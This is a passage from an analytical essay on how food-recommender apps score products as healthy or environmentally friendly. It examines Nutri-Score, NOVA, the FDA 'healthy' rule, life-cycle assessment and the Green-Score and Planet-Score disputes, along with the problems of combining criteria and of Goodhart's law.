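Predictive tests are harder to pass by accident. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from American health care, where hospitals used software to find the patients who most needed extra support. The software predicted future costs as a proxy for needs, which had face validity because sicker patients do cost more. But Black patients had cost less in the past than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. They also compared its predictions with patients' actual health, which the model did not use, and found that Black and white patients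 with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes the same kind of error by an employer who measures staff quality by past salaries and so builds existing pay gaps into the measure.

For a product score, the equivalent would be to follow people for years and compare their shopping with their health. This is expensive, and it tests diets rather than single products. A good result would support using the score to choose a basket of food, but it wouldn't show that the score ranked each product correctly.

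### How far people agree about values

Some criteria depend on human judgement from the start. A recommender might promise posts that express care for others, or its makers might train a model on dietitians' ratings. It then matters how far the raters agree.

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) measured this for social media using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, humility, tradition and achievement. They trained 1,079 Americans in the definitions and required them to pass a short test. Each participant then rated how strongly 30 posts from X, drawn from a pool of 5,211, expressed each value on a scale from 0 to 6.

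The researchers compared ratings by rank correlation, where 1 means that two people put the 19 values in the same order for a post and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.201 between two people and 0.260 between one person and the average of the others. A language model, GPT-4o, scored lower, at 0.165, but reached 0.294 after further training on posts that people had largely agreed about. When the researchers personalised its predictions using each participant's answers to 25 calibration questions, the correlation rose to 0.334, which means the personalised model matched people's judgements better than other people did.

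These numbers make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0, and a small change in one rating can move a value many places in the ranking. When two people both rated every value 0, they agreed perfectly, but the researchers had to leave the case out because the correlation is undefined. Epstein and colleagues call the measure extremely conservative and recommend using it only for comparisons.

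The average distance between one person's rating and everyone else's, which is easier to interpret, was about 1.6 points for caring and humility, 0.74 for the preservation of nature and 0.41 for personal security. The figure for nature may be low partly because many posts have nothing to do with nature and everybody gives them a 0, so it may be less encouraging for green recommenders than it seems. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value themselves helped to predict whether they saw it in a post.

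The study is about what posts express, which is a different kind of question from whether a detergent harms rivers. It suggests that many users will disagree with a single label for "caring" content, even if the makers define the term and train their raters. Personalising the label is a sensible response to that disagreement, but it would be a poor one for health labels, because people disagree about health partly over facts. A model that learned each user's idea of healthy food would label crisps as healthy for some people.

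### Combining the criteria

Makers with several valid criteria still need a rule for combining them into one ranking, and the choice of rule can decide which product ranks first. Suppose product P scores 90 out of 100 on nutrition and 20 on processing, where a high score means little processing, and product Q scores 60 on both.

| Rule | P | Q | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 70% nutrition and 30% processing | 69 | 60 | P |
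| Weighted sum, 50% each | 55 | 60 | Q |
| Weighted product, exponents 0.7 and 0.3 | 57.3 | 60 | Q |
| 70/30 sum, with a cap of 49 if any criterion is below 30 | 49 | 60 | Q |
| Veto: at least 30 on every criterion | Excluded | 60 | Q |
| Rank only products that are at least as good on every criterion | – | – | Neither |

With a weighted sum, a strength can make up for a weakness. If w is the weight on nutrition, P scores 90w + 20(1 − w) and Q always scores 60, so P wins when w exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Multiplying the scores penalises imbalance, and P loses even with the weights that made it win before. A cap limits how far nutrition can compensate for heavy processing, while a veto stops it compensating at all. The last rule avoids trade-offs, but it leaves most pairs of real products unranked because each product is usually better on at least one criterion.

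Weights in a sum are exchange rates between criteria, though people tend to read them as statements of importance. With 70/30, one point of nutrition is worth two and a third points of processing. How much a point represents depends on the scale. Suppose the makers rescale processing to run from 50 to 100 instead of 0 to 100, so that P's 20 becomes 60 and Q's 60 becomes 80. Neither product has changed, and Q is still less processed, but with equal weights P now scores 75 and Q 70, so P wins. If the makers publish "50% nutrition, 50% processing" without explaining how they built the two scales, users learn very little.

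They could try to avoid this by using only the order of products on each criterion. One way is majority voting among criteria, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose three breads rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on salt, B, C, A on fibre, and C, A, B on sugar. Then A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

The trouble is more general. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining voters' preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents as a startling answer to a basic question about collective decisions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply it to the dimensions of an adjective. If there are at least three products, and the criteria provide only rankings, no rule can always produce a complete and consistent overall order while meeting four conditions:

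- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- A product that wins on every criterion wins overall.
- The order of two products depends only on how those two compare on the criteria.
- No single criterion always decides.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden's preferred solution is to use more information than the order in which each criterion ranks the options. If differences on one criterion can be compared with differences on another, makers can use weighted sums, which satisfy all four conditions. But this comparability is an assumption about the world that makers have to defend, and the theorem doesn't supply the weights. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think many weightings usually remain admissible.

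Counting thresholds is a popular shortcut. One score in the recommender literature gives a food one point for each of seven WHO ranges it falls within. This is easy to explain and requires no explicit weights, but it treats all seven ranges as equally important. It also discards information. Under the bread rule, a loaf with 0.99 g of salt and 6.1 g of fibre ties with one that has 0.3 g and 12 g, because both meet the same two thresholds, although the second is better on both measures. A loaf with 1.01 g of salt loses a whole point, although it has only 0.02 g more salt than the first.

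Since no rule is uniquely correct, makers should probably test how much their ranking depends on the one they picked. If one loaf ranks above another under every weighting a reasonable dietitian might propose, they can report that order with some confidence. P and Q change places at a weighting of 57%, which is well within the range of reasonable opinion, so honest makers would show them as roughly level or let the user choose.

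### When people aim at the measure

A score can pass all these tests when it is new and fail them later because people have responded to it. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. The general version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops tracking a value when people make the measure their target, which is called proxy failure.

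American school districts, for example, estimated teachers' effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores and used the results to decide who kept their jobs. Good teaching raises test scores, but so does drilling pupils for the test. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the policy encouraged teachers to "teach to the test" and led schools to manipulate their scores. Rising scores therefore became a less reliable sign of good teaching.

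A criterion that measures a cause of health keeps some of its value when manufacturers aim at it, but one that measures only a sign of health may lose all of it. Suppose low-salt bread used to come mainly from bakers who also used wholegrain flour, so that low salt was a sign of a good loaf as well as good in itself. An app begins to reward low salt, and a factory reduces the salt in its white bread. Customers still benefit, but they can no longer infer much about the flour from low salt. If the app had rewarded short ingredient lists instead, the factory could have shortened its list without making the bread any better.

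Karpati and colleagues worry most about this kind of pressure on the food industry. They fear that millions of users could push manufacturers towards distorted standards, and that companies with high scores would then lobby for those standards. This would also affect people who never use the app, because shops would offer them the same products.

They also want makers to publish their criteria, and think this should involve no compromise because the algorithms are so simple. That seems too optimistic, since manufacturers would then know exactly what to aim at. But secrecy wouldn't help much, because a company that sells hundreds of products could probably work out a simple rule from their scores, while ordinary users would lose their only means of checking it. It would be better to publish the rule, prefer criteria that are causes, and regularly compare the scores with something the formula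 doesn't use, such as an independent assessment of a sample of products. If the two diverge, the makers need to revise the rule, preferably without waiting three decades, as the FDA did with its 1994 definition.

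## Healthy: nutrient scores, processing classes and legal definitions

Makers of a health recommender can usually adopt one of several sets of criteria published by governments and nutrition researchers. The best known in Europe is Nutri-Score, which apps such as Yuka build on. According to *Improvements to the Nutri-Score to address challenges identified in a Nordic setting*, it derives from a model that Oxford researchers developed for the British Food Standards Agency (FSA). France introduced it in 2017, and Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland have since adopted it. Other criteria are based on how a food is made or whether it contains enough of a recommended food group, and they often rate the same food differently.

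### How Nutri-Score grades a food

*Nutri-Score Questions & Answers* (2024), a guide from the French public health agency, Santé publique France, sets out the rules. For most foods, the manufacturer adds up points for energy, sugars, saturated fat and salt, then subtracts points for protein, fibre and the share of fruit, vegetables and legumes. A lower total is better. The right-hand columns show this calculation for a muesli with an invented but realistic label.

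| Per 100 g | First point above | Maximum points | Muesli contains | Muesli's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 335 kJ | 10, above 3,350 kJ | 1,600 kJ | 4 |
| Sugars | 3.4 g | 15, above 51 g | 16 g | 4 |
| Saturated fat | 1 g | 10, above 10 g | 1.4 g | 1 |
| Salt | 0.2 g | 20, above 4 g | 0.25 g | 1 |
| Protein | 2.4 g | 7, above 17 g | 10 g | 4 |
| Fibre | 3 g | 5, above 7.4 g | 8 g | 5 |
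| Fruit, vegetables, legumes | 40% | 5, above 80% | 15% | 0 |

The muesli has 10 points against it and 9 in its favour, so it scores 1. The cut-offs for turning scores into letters, as *The Nutri-Score 2023 algorithms* gives them, depend on the category:

| Grade | General foods | Fats, oils, nuts and seeds | Drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or less | −6 or less | Water only |
| B | 1 to 2 | −5 to 2 | 2 or less |
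| C | 3 to 10 | 3 to 10 | 3 to 6 |
| D | 11 to 18 | 11 to 18 | 7 to 9 |
| E | 19 or more | 19 or more | 10 or more |

The muesli narrowly gets a B. Once a food has 11 or more points against it, its protein stops counting, unless the food is cheese. If the manufacturer added 1.5 g of sugar, the muesli's sugar points would rise from 4 to 5, bringing the total against it to 11. It would then lose its 4 points for protein, so its score would jump from 1 to 6 and its grade would fall to C. The rule presumably exists to stop makers of sugary or fatty products from getting a good grade by adding protein. It works like the caps on composite scores and causes the same sudden jumps.

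Fats, oils, nuts and seeds have their own table, which uses energy from saturated fat instead of total energy and adds points for the share of fat that is saturated. Olive oil with 14 g of saturated fat per 100 g gets 4 points for energy from saturated fat and 1 for the saturated share. Olive oil counts as fruit here, which subtracts 5 points, so it scores 0 and gets a B. Drinks have much tighter limits on sugar and energy, and any non-nutritive sweetener, such as sucralose, adds 4 points. Red meat can earn at most 2 points for protein.

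### What the revision changed

A scientific committee from the seven countries drew up these revised rules in 2022 and 2023 because some of the original grades conflicted with national dietary guidelines. Olive oil got a C, the score barely distinguished wholegrain from refined bread, and diet drinks could get a B.

The committee lengthened the scales for sugar and salt and raised the amounts of fibre and protein needed to earn points. *Nutri-Score update*, from CRESS, the French research centre whose team helped design the label, gives the reasons. The European Food Safety Authority had found no level of sugar intake without some risk to health, and too much sodium raises blood pressure. The new fibre thresholds were meant to separate wholegrain products from refined ones. Under the original rules, the muesli had 9 points against it and 10 in its favour, which earned it an A.

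The countries had told the committee to keep one calculation for all food groups as far as possible, to score per 100 g or 100 ml, and to retain the main components. Within those limits, the committee tested scenarios on databases of branded products and compared the results with dietary guidelines. This is a sensible way to revise a score, but because the committee adjusted the new version until it agreed with the guidelines, that agreement is weak evidence that the score is valid.

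Santé publique France's *Nutri-Score* dates the change of formula to 1 January 2024 in Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands, 5 March 2024 in Luxembourg and 16 March 2025 in France. French manufacturers have two years to update their packaging, so until March 2027 two mueslis sold at the same time may carry grades from different formulas. A recommender that copies grades from packets will compare such products wrongly unless it recalculates the grades with a single formula.

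Ducrot and Serry (2026), in *Evaluation of the Nutri-Score 2025 Campaign*, report that the score changes for 30 to 40% of products. Sarda, Kesse-Guyot and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity between the updated version of the front-of-pack nutrition label Nutri-Score*, calculated the old and updated scores for 129,950 products on the French market. The grade got worse for 29% of them, improved for 6% and stayed the same for 65%, although the foods themselves were the same. An app that follows Nutri-Score therefore has to tell its users when the formula changes, or they will think that the recipes have changed.

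### Classes of processing

NOVA, which researchers at the University of São Paulo proposed, ignores nutrient content and sorts foods into four groups by how and why people process them:

1. Unprocessed or minimally processed foods, such as fruit, rice, eggs, plain milk and frozen vegetables.
2. Culinary ingredients, such as oil, butter, sugar and salt.
3. Processed foods, made by adding ingredients from the second group to foods from the first. Cheese, fresh bread and vegetables canned with salt belong here.
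4. Ultra-processed foods, which undergo industrial processes such as hydrogenation or extrusion, or contain substances that home cooks rarely use, such as flavourings, emulsifiers, dyes and modified starches.

If the muesli contains only oats, nuts, raisins and sugar, it belongs in the third group. Adding a little vanilla flavouring moves it to the fourth group but doesn't change its Nutri-Score.

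Labels don't usually mention extrusion, so databases infer a product's processing class from its ingredients. Open Food Facts, the volunteer-run database Sarda and colleagues used, puts every product in group 1 by default and moves it only if an ingredient indicates more processing. When the database fails to recognise such an ingredient, the product looks less processed than it is. Sarda and colleagues checked the products in group 1 and had to move 723 of them, about 5%.

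### Traffic lights and recipe scores

In the United Kingdom, many food packets carry a green, amber or red light for each of fat, saturated fat, sugars and salt. A food gets a red light if 100 g contains more than 17.5 g of fat, 5 g of saturated fat, 22.5 g of sugars or 1.5 g of salt. The limits for drinks are half as high. *Evaluation of energy density and levels of fat, sugar, and salt* (Dicken, van Tulleken and colleagues, 2026) calls the rationale for these red cut-offs unclear.

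Researchers who study recipe recommenders often convert the traffic lights into a score, with 1 point for green, 2 for amber and 3 for red. A recipe's total ranges from 4 (best) to 12 (worst). If the muesli has 8 g of fat, it gets two greens and two ambers, for a total of 6. The score counts only what is bad about a dish and gives no credit for fibre or vegetables.

The other common recipe score counts how many of seven WHO ranges a recipe meets, but the WHO intended such ranges for a person's whole diet. One range is 15 to 30% of energy from fat. A salmon fillet fails because it gets more than half of its energy from fat, although someone who eats it with potatoes and vegetables can easily stay within the range over the day. The score makes more sense for complete meals than for single foods, though a good meal can also fall outside the ranges.

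### Legal definitions in the United States

The FDA's replacement for its 1994 definition of "healthy" took effect on 28 April 2025, two months late because of a presidential freeze on new regulations. Manufacturers may already use the new criteria and must comply by 25 February 2028. That deadline had not changed as of December 2026, according to *FDA's updated healthy claim gives food brands a reason to review packaging* (Nordqvist, 2026).

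Covington's *FDA issues long awaited healthy rule* (2024), a law firm's summary, calls the FDA's new method for defining "healthy" a "food group equivalent" approach. To qualify, a product generally has to contain a minimum amount of a recommended food, such as vegetables or whole grains, and stay within limits for saturated fat, sodium and added sugars. A nutritionally poor product can no longer qualify through added vitamins. FDLI's *FDA final rule updates the healthy nutrient content claim* (2025) lists fortified fruit punch among the foods that will no longer qualify, and nuts, seeds and certain oils among those that newly do.

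The limits vary by food type. For saturated fat, FoodNavigator's *FDA issues final rule on ‘healthy’ claim, updates requirements* (2024) gives 10% of the recommended daily maximum for dairy products and eggs, 15% for main dishes and 20% for whole meals. Water, tea and coffee with fewer than 5 calories per serving qualify automatically, even if they contain artificial sweeteners, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA issues final “healthy” rule*.

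On 28 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2244, which creates a voluntary, state-backed certification for foods that are not ultra-processed. Hyslop (2026) reports in *Healthy or ultra-processed* that the state's health department has until 1 June 2029 to accredit the bodies that will certify products, so a recommender can't rely on this label yet. Hyslop also notes that a manufacturer can spend months cutting sugar and salt and adding wholegrain, then find that an emulsifier still keeps its product from qualifying.

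The federal government published its own draft definition of ultra-processed food on 2 December 2026. Zimmerman (2026), in *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods*, reports that certified food colours or non-nutritive sweeteners would automatically make a product ultra-processed. Preservatives and ingredients that modify flavour or texture might do so too, with some exemptions. The draft is open for comment for 30 days. It is intended for research, but Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said it could inform front-of-pack labels. Crawford (2026), in *Trump administration proposes UPF definition as industry warns of unintended consequences*, reports that industry groups warn of higher costs and confused consumers.

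A definition based on ingredient lists is easier to check than one that also refers to factory processes, but it may also be easier to game. A sweet maker could escape the automatic rule by replacing a certified dye with beetroot juice, without reducing the sugar.

### Where the criteria disagree

Applying four of these systems to everyday products, with typical label values, gives the following results:

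| Product | Nutri-Score | NOVA group | UK traffic lights | FDA "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie-free iced tea with sucralose | C | 4 | No red | Yes |
| Olive oil | B | 2 | Red for fat and saturated fat | Yes |
| Unsalted almonds | A | 1 | Red for fat | Yes |
| Sliced white bread with an emulsifier | C | 4 | No red | No |

An American manufacturer may call the iced tea "healthy", while the draft federal definition would class it as ultra-processed. Both classifications are correct under their own criteria, because the FDA rule is based on the tea having almost no calories and the draft definition on its containing a sweetener. The almonds get a red light for fat because the traffic lights count fat in nuts the same way as fat in sausages. Only the separate light for saturated fat reflects the difference.

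Studies of thousands of products find the same pattern. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 1 when two systems always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. *An investigation of the change in alignment between the Health Star Rating* compared NOVA with the Australian nutrient score, which awards up to five stars, and found a kappa of 0.09. The study set its pass mark at 2.5 stars, and 73.7% of the ultra-processed products reached it.

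Nutrient scores agree much better with each other than with NOVA. In *The Healthiness of Packaged Food and Beverage Products*, three nutrient models, including Nutri-Score, classified 86% of 3,548 products sold in Saudi Arabia the same way, with a kappa of 0.74. This suggests that nutrient scores conflict with NOVA mostly because they measure a different property. Systems that measure similar things can still differ in strictness. Of 1,064 Swedish products in *The Nutrient Profiling of Swedish Food Products*, 47% earned a Nutri-Score of A or B, but only 34% met the criteria for the Keyhole, the Nordic label for healthier food.

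Nutri-Score and NOVA overlap because ultra-processed foods tend to contain more sugar, salt and fat. Sarda and colleagues found that 63.2% of the ultra-processed products get a D or E under the revised Nutri-Score rules, up from 55.4%. The share with an A or B fell from 22.1% to 12.5%, but that still leaves about 10,000 products with a good Nutri-Score that NOVA classes as ultra-processed. Many of them are canned vegetables with additives or meat substitutes made from legumes. Conversely, 34.1% of pure fruit juices get a D or E although they are in NOVA's least processed group.

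A recommender could show a food's nutrient score and processing class separately or combine them. If it combines them, its makers have to decide how heavily to weigh an emulsifier relative to a given amount of sugar, and neither system specifies this.

### Evidence that the criteria track disease

The evidence on these systems comes from cohort studies, which compare people who already eat differently, and from short trials that measure food intake or weight. No trial has run the ideal test, which would assign thousands of people to follow one of the systems for decades and count who falls ill.

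In one of the largest cohort studies on Nutri-Score, Mélanie Deschasaux and colleagues (2018) scored the diets of 471,495 adults in ten European countries with the nutrient model behind the original label and followed the participants for about 15 years. The fifth with the worst scores developed cancer at a rate 7% higher than the fifth with the best (hazard ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.10). The researchers adjusted for smoking, exercise and other differences, but an association this small could still come from something they measured badly or not at all. The study also scored whole diets with the old formula, so it can't show that a muesli rated B is better for anyone than one rated C.

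Expert opinion is a more direct test of individual products. *Evaluation of Nutri-Score and NewTools-score in a Norwegian setting* had 29 nutrition experts rate the healthiness of 100 foods and drinks from 1 to 6. For products with a revised Nutri-Score of A, 86% of the ratings were 4 or higher, compared with 13% for products with an E. Ratings for products with a B were almost evenly split, with 54% at 4 or higher. On this evidence, it seems reasonable for a recommender to rank an A above an E, but a user shouldn't give much weight to the difference between a B and a C.

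The associations for NOVA are often larger. In 2024, Melissa Lane and colleagues reviewed pooled analyses covering almost 10 million people. Those who ate more ultra-processed food had a 50% higher risk of dying from cardiovascular disease (risk ratio 1.50, 95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.63). But Lane and colleagues rated the certainty of this finding as very low, partly because it comes from observational studies. People who eat a lot of ultra-processed food also differ from other people in income, working hours and many other respects.

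NOVA has some support from trials too. In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health had 20 adults live in a clinic for four weeks and fed them ultra-processed meals for half that time and minimally processed meals for the other half, in random order. The meals offered had similar amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fibre and sodium, and participants could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the minimally processed diet they lost 0.9 kg. However, the ultra-processed solid food had more energy per gram, so the trial doesn't show that processing itself was the cause.

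Samuel Dicken also led a trial, published in 2025, that assigned 55 adults to eight weeks of each kind of food. Both diets followed British dietary guidelines. Participants lost 2.1% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.1% on ultra-processed food, so processing seems to matter even when the nutrients are good. Neither trial separates the effects of flavourings, emulsifiers and soft textures, so a score that penalises a particular additive needs other evidence about that additive.

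### Objections and replies

Critics often object that Nutri-Score ignores processing. Sarda and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop the label, reply that nutrition and processing are two dimensions of a food's effect on health, and that a nutrition label should describe the first. This is a good defence of a nutrition label, but a weaker one of an app that promises "healthy" food and shows only the Nutri-Score.

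A second objection is that a formula with plus and minus points lets fibre offset sugar. Dicken and colleagues say the FSA model, from which Nutri-Score took its structure, lacks evidence for such offsetting. The rule that stops protein from counting limits the problem, but fibre and fruit still count however much sugar a product contains.

Others complain about the revisions. *Beyond Nutrient Profiling*, a review of the label's strengths and limits, sees them as a sign that the system can follow the science, but also as a possible threat to consumers' trust, especially when nobody explains the reasons clearly. The better remedy is probably to explain the changes, since the old formula would have kept giving olive oil a C. The label is also voluntary, so companies can leave a bad grade off the packet. *New Nutri-Score* (2026), by the consumer organisation foodwatch, welcomes the update but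 calls this its only weak point. An app can calculate the missing grade if it has the recipe data.

Critics call NOVA ambiguous and hard to apply. Some members of the British government have also said it is too broad for policy and that existing rules already cover ultra-processed products. Dicken and colleagues tested the claim about existing rules on 1,636 ultra-processed products from a national diet survey. The FSA model, which the UK uses to restrict advertising, classed 57.6% of them as less healthy, and 48.2% had at least one red traffic light, so existing rules don't cover a large share of them.

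The researchers then built stricter models by applying British dietary advice to individual products. The least strict of these flagged 91.5% of the ultra-processed products. The muesli would also fail this model if 10 of its 16 g of sugars are added, because added sugars would then supply about 10% of its energy, and the limit is 5%.

Dicken and colleagues conclude that current rules are too lenient, which is plausible. But their results don't show that NOVA identifies anything the strict models would miss. The mildest model also flagged 91.6% of products that were merely processed, so it hardly distinguishes them from ultra-processed ones. The strictest model, which flagged 98.7% of ultra-processed products, adds an energy limit of 125 kcal per 100 g, taken from a goal for whole diets. Ordinary wholemeal bread would fail, at well over 200 kcal, and Dicken and colleagues acknowledge that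 unsalted nuts would too. A recommender can do little ranking with a criterion that nearly every product fails.

### Portion, diet and person

All the Nutri-Score tables use values per 100 g or 100 ml. A frozen pizza with 1.2 g of salt per 100 g gets 5 points for salt whether it weighs 150 g or 400 g. Someone who eats the whole 400 g pizza takes in 4.8 g of salt, most of the 6 g daily maximum for adults in British guidelines. Scoring by portion, as the FDA does with its calorie limit for drinks, brings back the problem of deciding what a portion is.

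Health also depends on the combination of foods a person eats. Olive oil is a good choice on a salad, but not as most of a diet. Dicken and colleagues point out that people can avoid everything the FSA model classes as less healthy and still consume more salt, free sugars and saturated fat than the government recommends. A recommender with data on the user's whole basket could account for this better than a packet label, for instance by suggesting beans to someone whose groceries contain little fibre, even if their bread is already rated A.

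A food also gets the same score for everyone. Wholemeal bread rated A will make someone with coeliac disease ill. Salt matters more for a person with high blood pressure than its weight in the formula reflects, and an underweight patient may need the energy that lowers a food's score. Developers can adjust the criteria for such users, but they then need evidence for each adjustment and can no longer cite the public agency's approval of the original score.

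## Environmentally friendly: life-cycle estimates and the choices inside them

Nutrition scores are based on figures that manufacturers have to print on the packet. Manufacturers don't have to report how much a product warms the climate or pollutes rivers, and testing the product itself wouldn't reveal it. Makers of green recommenders therefore usually rely on life-cycle assessment (LCA), an estimate of a product's environmental impacts from raw material to disposal. The international standards body ISO sets out the procedure in *Environmental management — Life cycle assessment — Requirements and guidelines* (2006), or ISO 14044.

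### How an assessment works, and where values enter

Analysts first set the goal of the estimate by deciding which question it should answer. A shopper may wonder whether to buy beef or lentils, or which of two packets of beef to buy. Average figures for each food are good enough for the first question, but they can't distinguish between the two packets. Choosing the goal is already a value judgement, because it determines which decisions the result can inform.

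Next, analysts choose a functional unit, the amount of benefit for which they count the impacts. Suppose food A emits 3 kg of CO2-equivalent per kilogram and contains 250 g of protein per kilogram, while food B emits 1 kg and contains 50 g. (CO2-equivalent converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 that would warm the climate as much.) Per kilogram, B emits a third as much as A. But 100 g of protein takes 400 g of A, which emits 1.2 kg, or 2 kg of B, which emits 2 kg. Both units are valid, but protein makes sense for comparing beans with chicken and very little for comparing lettuce with strawberries, so analysts have to decide what people eat the food for.

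Counting emissions per kilogram also favours high yields. A hypothetical conventional wheat field emits 3 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per hectare and yields 8 tonnes of wheat, while an organic field emits 2 tonnes and yields 4. The organic field is better per hectare, but its wheat is worse per kilogram, at 500 g against 375 g. Someone who thinks the world needs a fixed amount of wheat will prefer to count per kilogram, while someone who worries about the state of a particular valley has a reason to count per hectare.

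The system boundary determines which processes count. For food, it usually runs from farming through processing, packaging, transport and sale to consumption. This leaves out what else could happen on the land. If trees would grow on a pasture without cattle, one could add the carbon they would have stored to the beef's footprint. One could also count the hedges around the pasture in the farmer's favour. Both decisions depend on what we hold a farm responsible for.

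The inventory lists everything that crosses the boundary, such as fertiliser and diesel going in and methane and nitrates coming out. A dairy cow produces milk and eventually meat, so analysts have to divide her emissions between them. Dividing by weight puts nearly all of them on the milk, while dividing by price shifts some to the beef. Analysts also have to fill gaps in the data, often with averages. ADEME, the French environment agency, runs a public database called Agribalyse with partners, and its *FAQ : Affichage environnemental dans le secteur alimentaire* (2025) gives the example of an "average" baguette. A stricter option is to assume the worst about anything a producer hasn't documented. This encourages disclosure, but it gives a small farm with good practices and no paperwork the same figure as a farm with bad practices.

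Analysts then convert the inventory into impacts, using a factor for each conversion. The EU's standard method, the Product Environmental Footprint (PEF), has 16 impact categories, including climate change, land use, water consumption and ionising radiation. A tonne of methane warms the climate about as much as 27 tonnes of CO2 over 100 years and about as much as 80 tonnes over 20 years, so choosing a period means judging how much the near future matters. Biodiversity has no category of its own because experts haven't agreed on how to measure it, although at least eight of the 16 categories are relevant to it.

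Finally, the categories have to be weighted to get a single score. France's biodiversity agency examined the PEF weights in *Projet gouvernemental d'affichage environnemental alimentaire* (2025). Climate change gets 21%, and the other categories get between 2% and 9%. Without the EU's correction, which reduces the weight of impacts that scientists measure less reliably, the weights would run from 3% to 13%. The correction limits the noise that unreliable figures add to the score, but it also lowers the weight of toxicity to freshwater life, the category where pesticides mostly count, to 2% because so little is known about many substances and their effects.

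Pizzol and colleagues (2016) point out that ISO 14044 describes this last step, weighting, as "not scientifically based" and bars it from studies meant to support public comparisons between products. In a later technical specification on weighting, ISO declines to recommend any method because all of them rest on value choices. A green grade on a shopping app is a public comparison between products. The app's makers can hardly avoid using weights, but they should present them as their own judgement rather than as a finding.

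### The Green-Score

Open Food Facts uses the Green-Score, which is meant to correct some weaknesses of LCA. The French consultancy ECO2 Initiative launched it in January 2021 as the Eco-Score, and it now belongs to a collective that includes Open Food Facts. GS1 Belgium & Luxembourg's *Manuel consacré à la fourniture des informations produits relatives au Green-score* (2025), a guide for companies that supply product data, gives the formula as LCA plus bonuses minus penalties. The LCA figures come from Agribalyse, which has averages for about 2,500 food categories. The collective converts these figures into a base score out of 100, where higher is better.

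The Belgian retailer Colruyt explains the base and the adjustments in *Green-score*, its guide for customers. The last column applies the rules to an organic chocolate biscuit, using invented figures.

| Part of the score | Possible points | What determines them | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle base | 0 to 100 | Average impact of the product's category per kilogram | 55 |
| Production method | 0 to +20 | 15 for an organic label; 10 for fair trade, sustainable farming, sustainable fish or certain French quality labels | +15 |
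| Transport | 0 to +15 | Distance and means of transport for each ingredient | +6 |
| Country policy | −5 to +5 | The producing countries' rank on an environmental index from Yale and Columbia | Not counted |
| Packaging | −15 to 0 | Materials and how recyclable they are | −8 |
| Biodiversity | −10 to 0 | Uncertified palm oil, depleted fish stocks | −10 |
| Total | | | 58 |

Each ingredient gets a transport score out of 100. The calculation averages these scores, weighted by each ingredient's share of the recipe, and multiplies the result by 0.15, so the biscuit's score of 40 becomes 6 points. Open Food Facts' software documentation, *ProductOpener::EnvironmentalScore*, adds that country policy doesn't count if the product already has a bonus for its production method.

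FoodNavigator's *First Nutri-Score for nutrition, now Eco-Score for the environment* (2021) gives the original cut-offs as 80 points for an A, 60 for a B, 40 for a C and 20 for a D. The biscuit would have got a C. With certified palm oil it would have scored 68 and got a B. Without the organic label, and with the full 5-point penalty for country policy, it would have scored 38 and got a D. The label is therefore worth 20 points here, although the table gives it 15. The current scale has seven grades, from A+ to F.

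Every biscuit in the category starts from the same 55 points, so an app that suggests a greener chocolate biscuit chooses it only by labels, origin, packaging and palm oil. The life-cycle assessment affects the order only when the app compares different categories, such as biscuits and apples. Users who see "based on life-cycle assessment" would probably not expect this.

The sizes of the adjustments are also hard to justify. An organic label earns 15 points on both beef and lentils, whatever difference organic farming makes to each. A fair-trade label earns as many points as one for sustainable fishing. Fair-trade standards include some environmental rules, but their main purpose is to help producers earn a decent living, which is a different value from the environmental friendliness the score is meant to measure. Missing data can also prevent a criterion from distinguishing between products.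 According to Colruyt Group, every product in its version loses 5 points for country policy because the company doesn't yet know where all the ingredients come from.

### The dispute over grazing cattle

In January 2023, the European organic farming federation IFOAM and its French members took the Eco-Score to court. The dispute was about the name, because EU law restricts the use of "eco" on food labels to organic products, and also about the method. FoodNavigator's *European organic association launches lawsuit over environmental labelling* (2023) reports that IFOAM argued the score favoured intensive farming and neglected biodiversity. François Martin, a co-founder of Yuka, which also uses the score, called the lawsuit an attempt to kill the score in favour of Planet-Score, a rival he said the organic industry had made for itself. The two sides announced a settlement in IFOAM Organics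 Europe's *ECOSCORE* (2024), and the Eco-Score became the Green-Score.

Planet-Score grades food from A to E and adds separate grades for pesticides, biodiversity and climate. Planet-score (2021) originally justified this approach by arguing that counting impacts per kilogram favours intensive farms, and that LCA handles pesticides badly and omits wildlife, antibiotics and imported deforestation. Planet-score (2023), a method note, argues for also counting farming's environmental benefits. Planet-Score's makers think people should eat less but better meat, from grazing herds, because pastures store carbon, shelter wildlife and don't compete directly with crops for human consumption.

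In November 2025, Tom Bry-Chevalier and Victor Fighiera accused the Planet-score label of making red meat look green. Their article in the French environmental magazine Bon Pote, *Planet-Score*, points out that the median grade for beef is C and that some beef gets an A. Planet-score (2026) replied that more than three quarters of the roughly 58,000 products with a farming-method label get a D or E. Both claims can be true, since the reply's figure covers all kinds of livestock.

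The most technical dispute is over methane. Planet-Score counts a tonne of it as 13.8 tonnes of CO2 instead of 27, using a metric called GWP*. Methane breaks down much faster than CO2, so a herd of constant size roughly maintains the warming it has already caused and adds little more. GWP* therefore responds mainly to changes in emissions. Planet-Score quotes the view of France's High Council for Climate that GWP* better reflects how emissions affect temperature, while Bon Pote quotes the same council's warning that the metric is unsuitable for life-cycle analyses.

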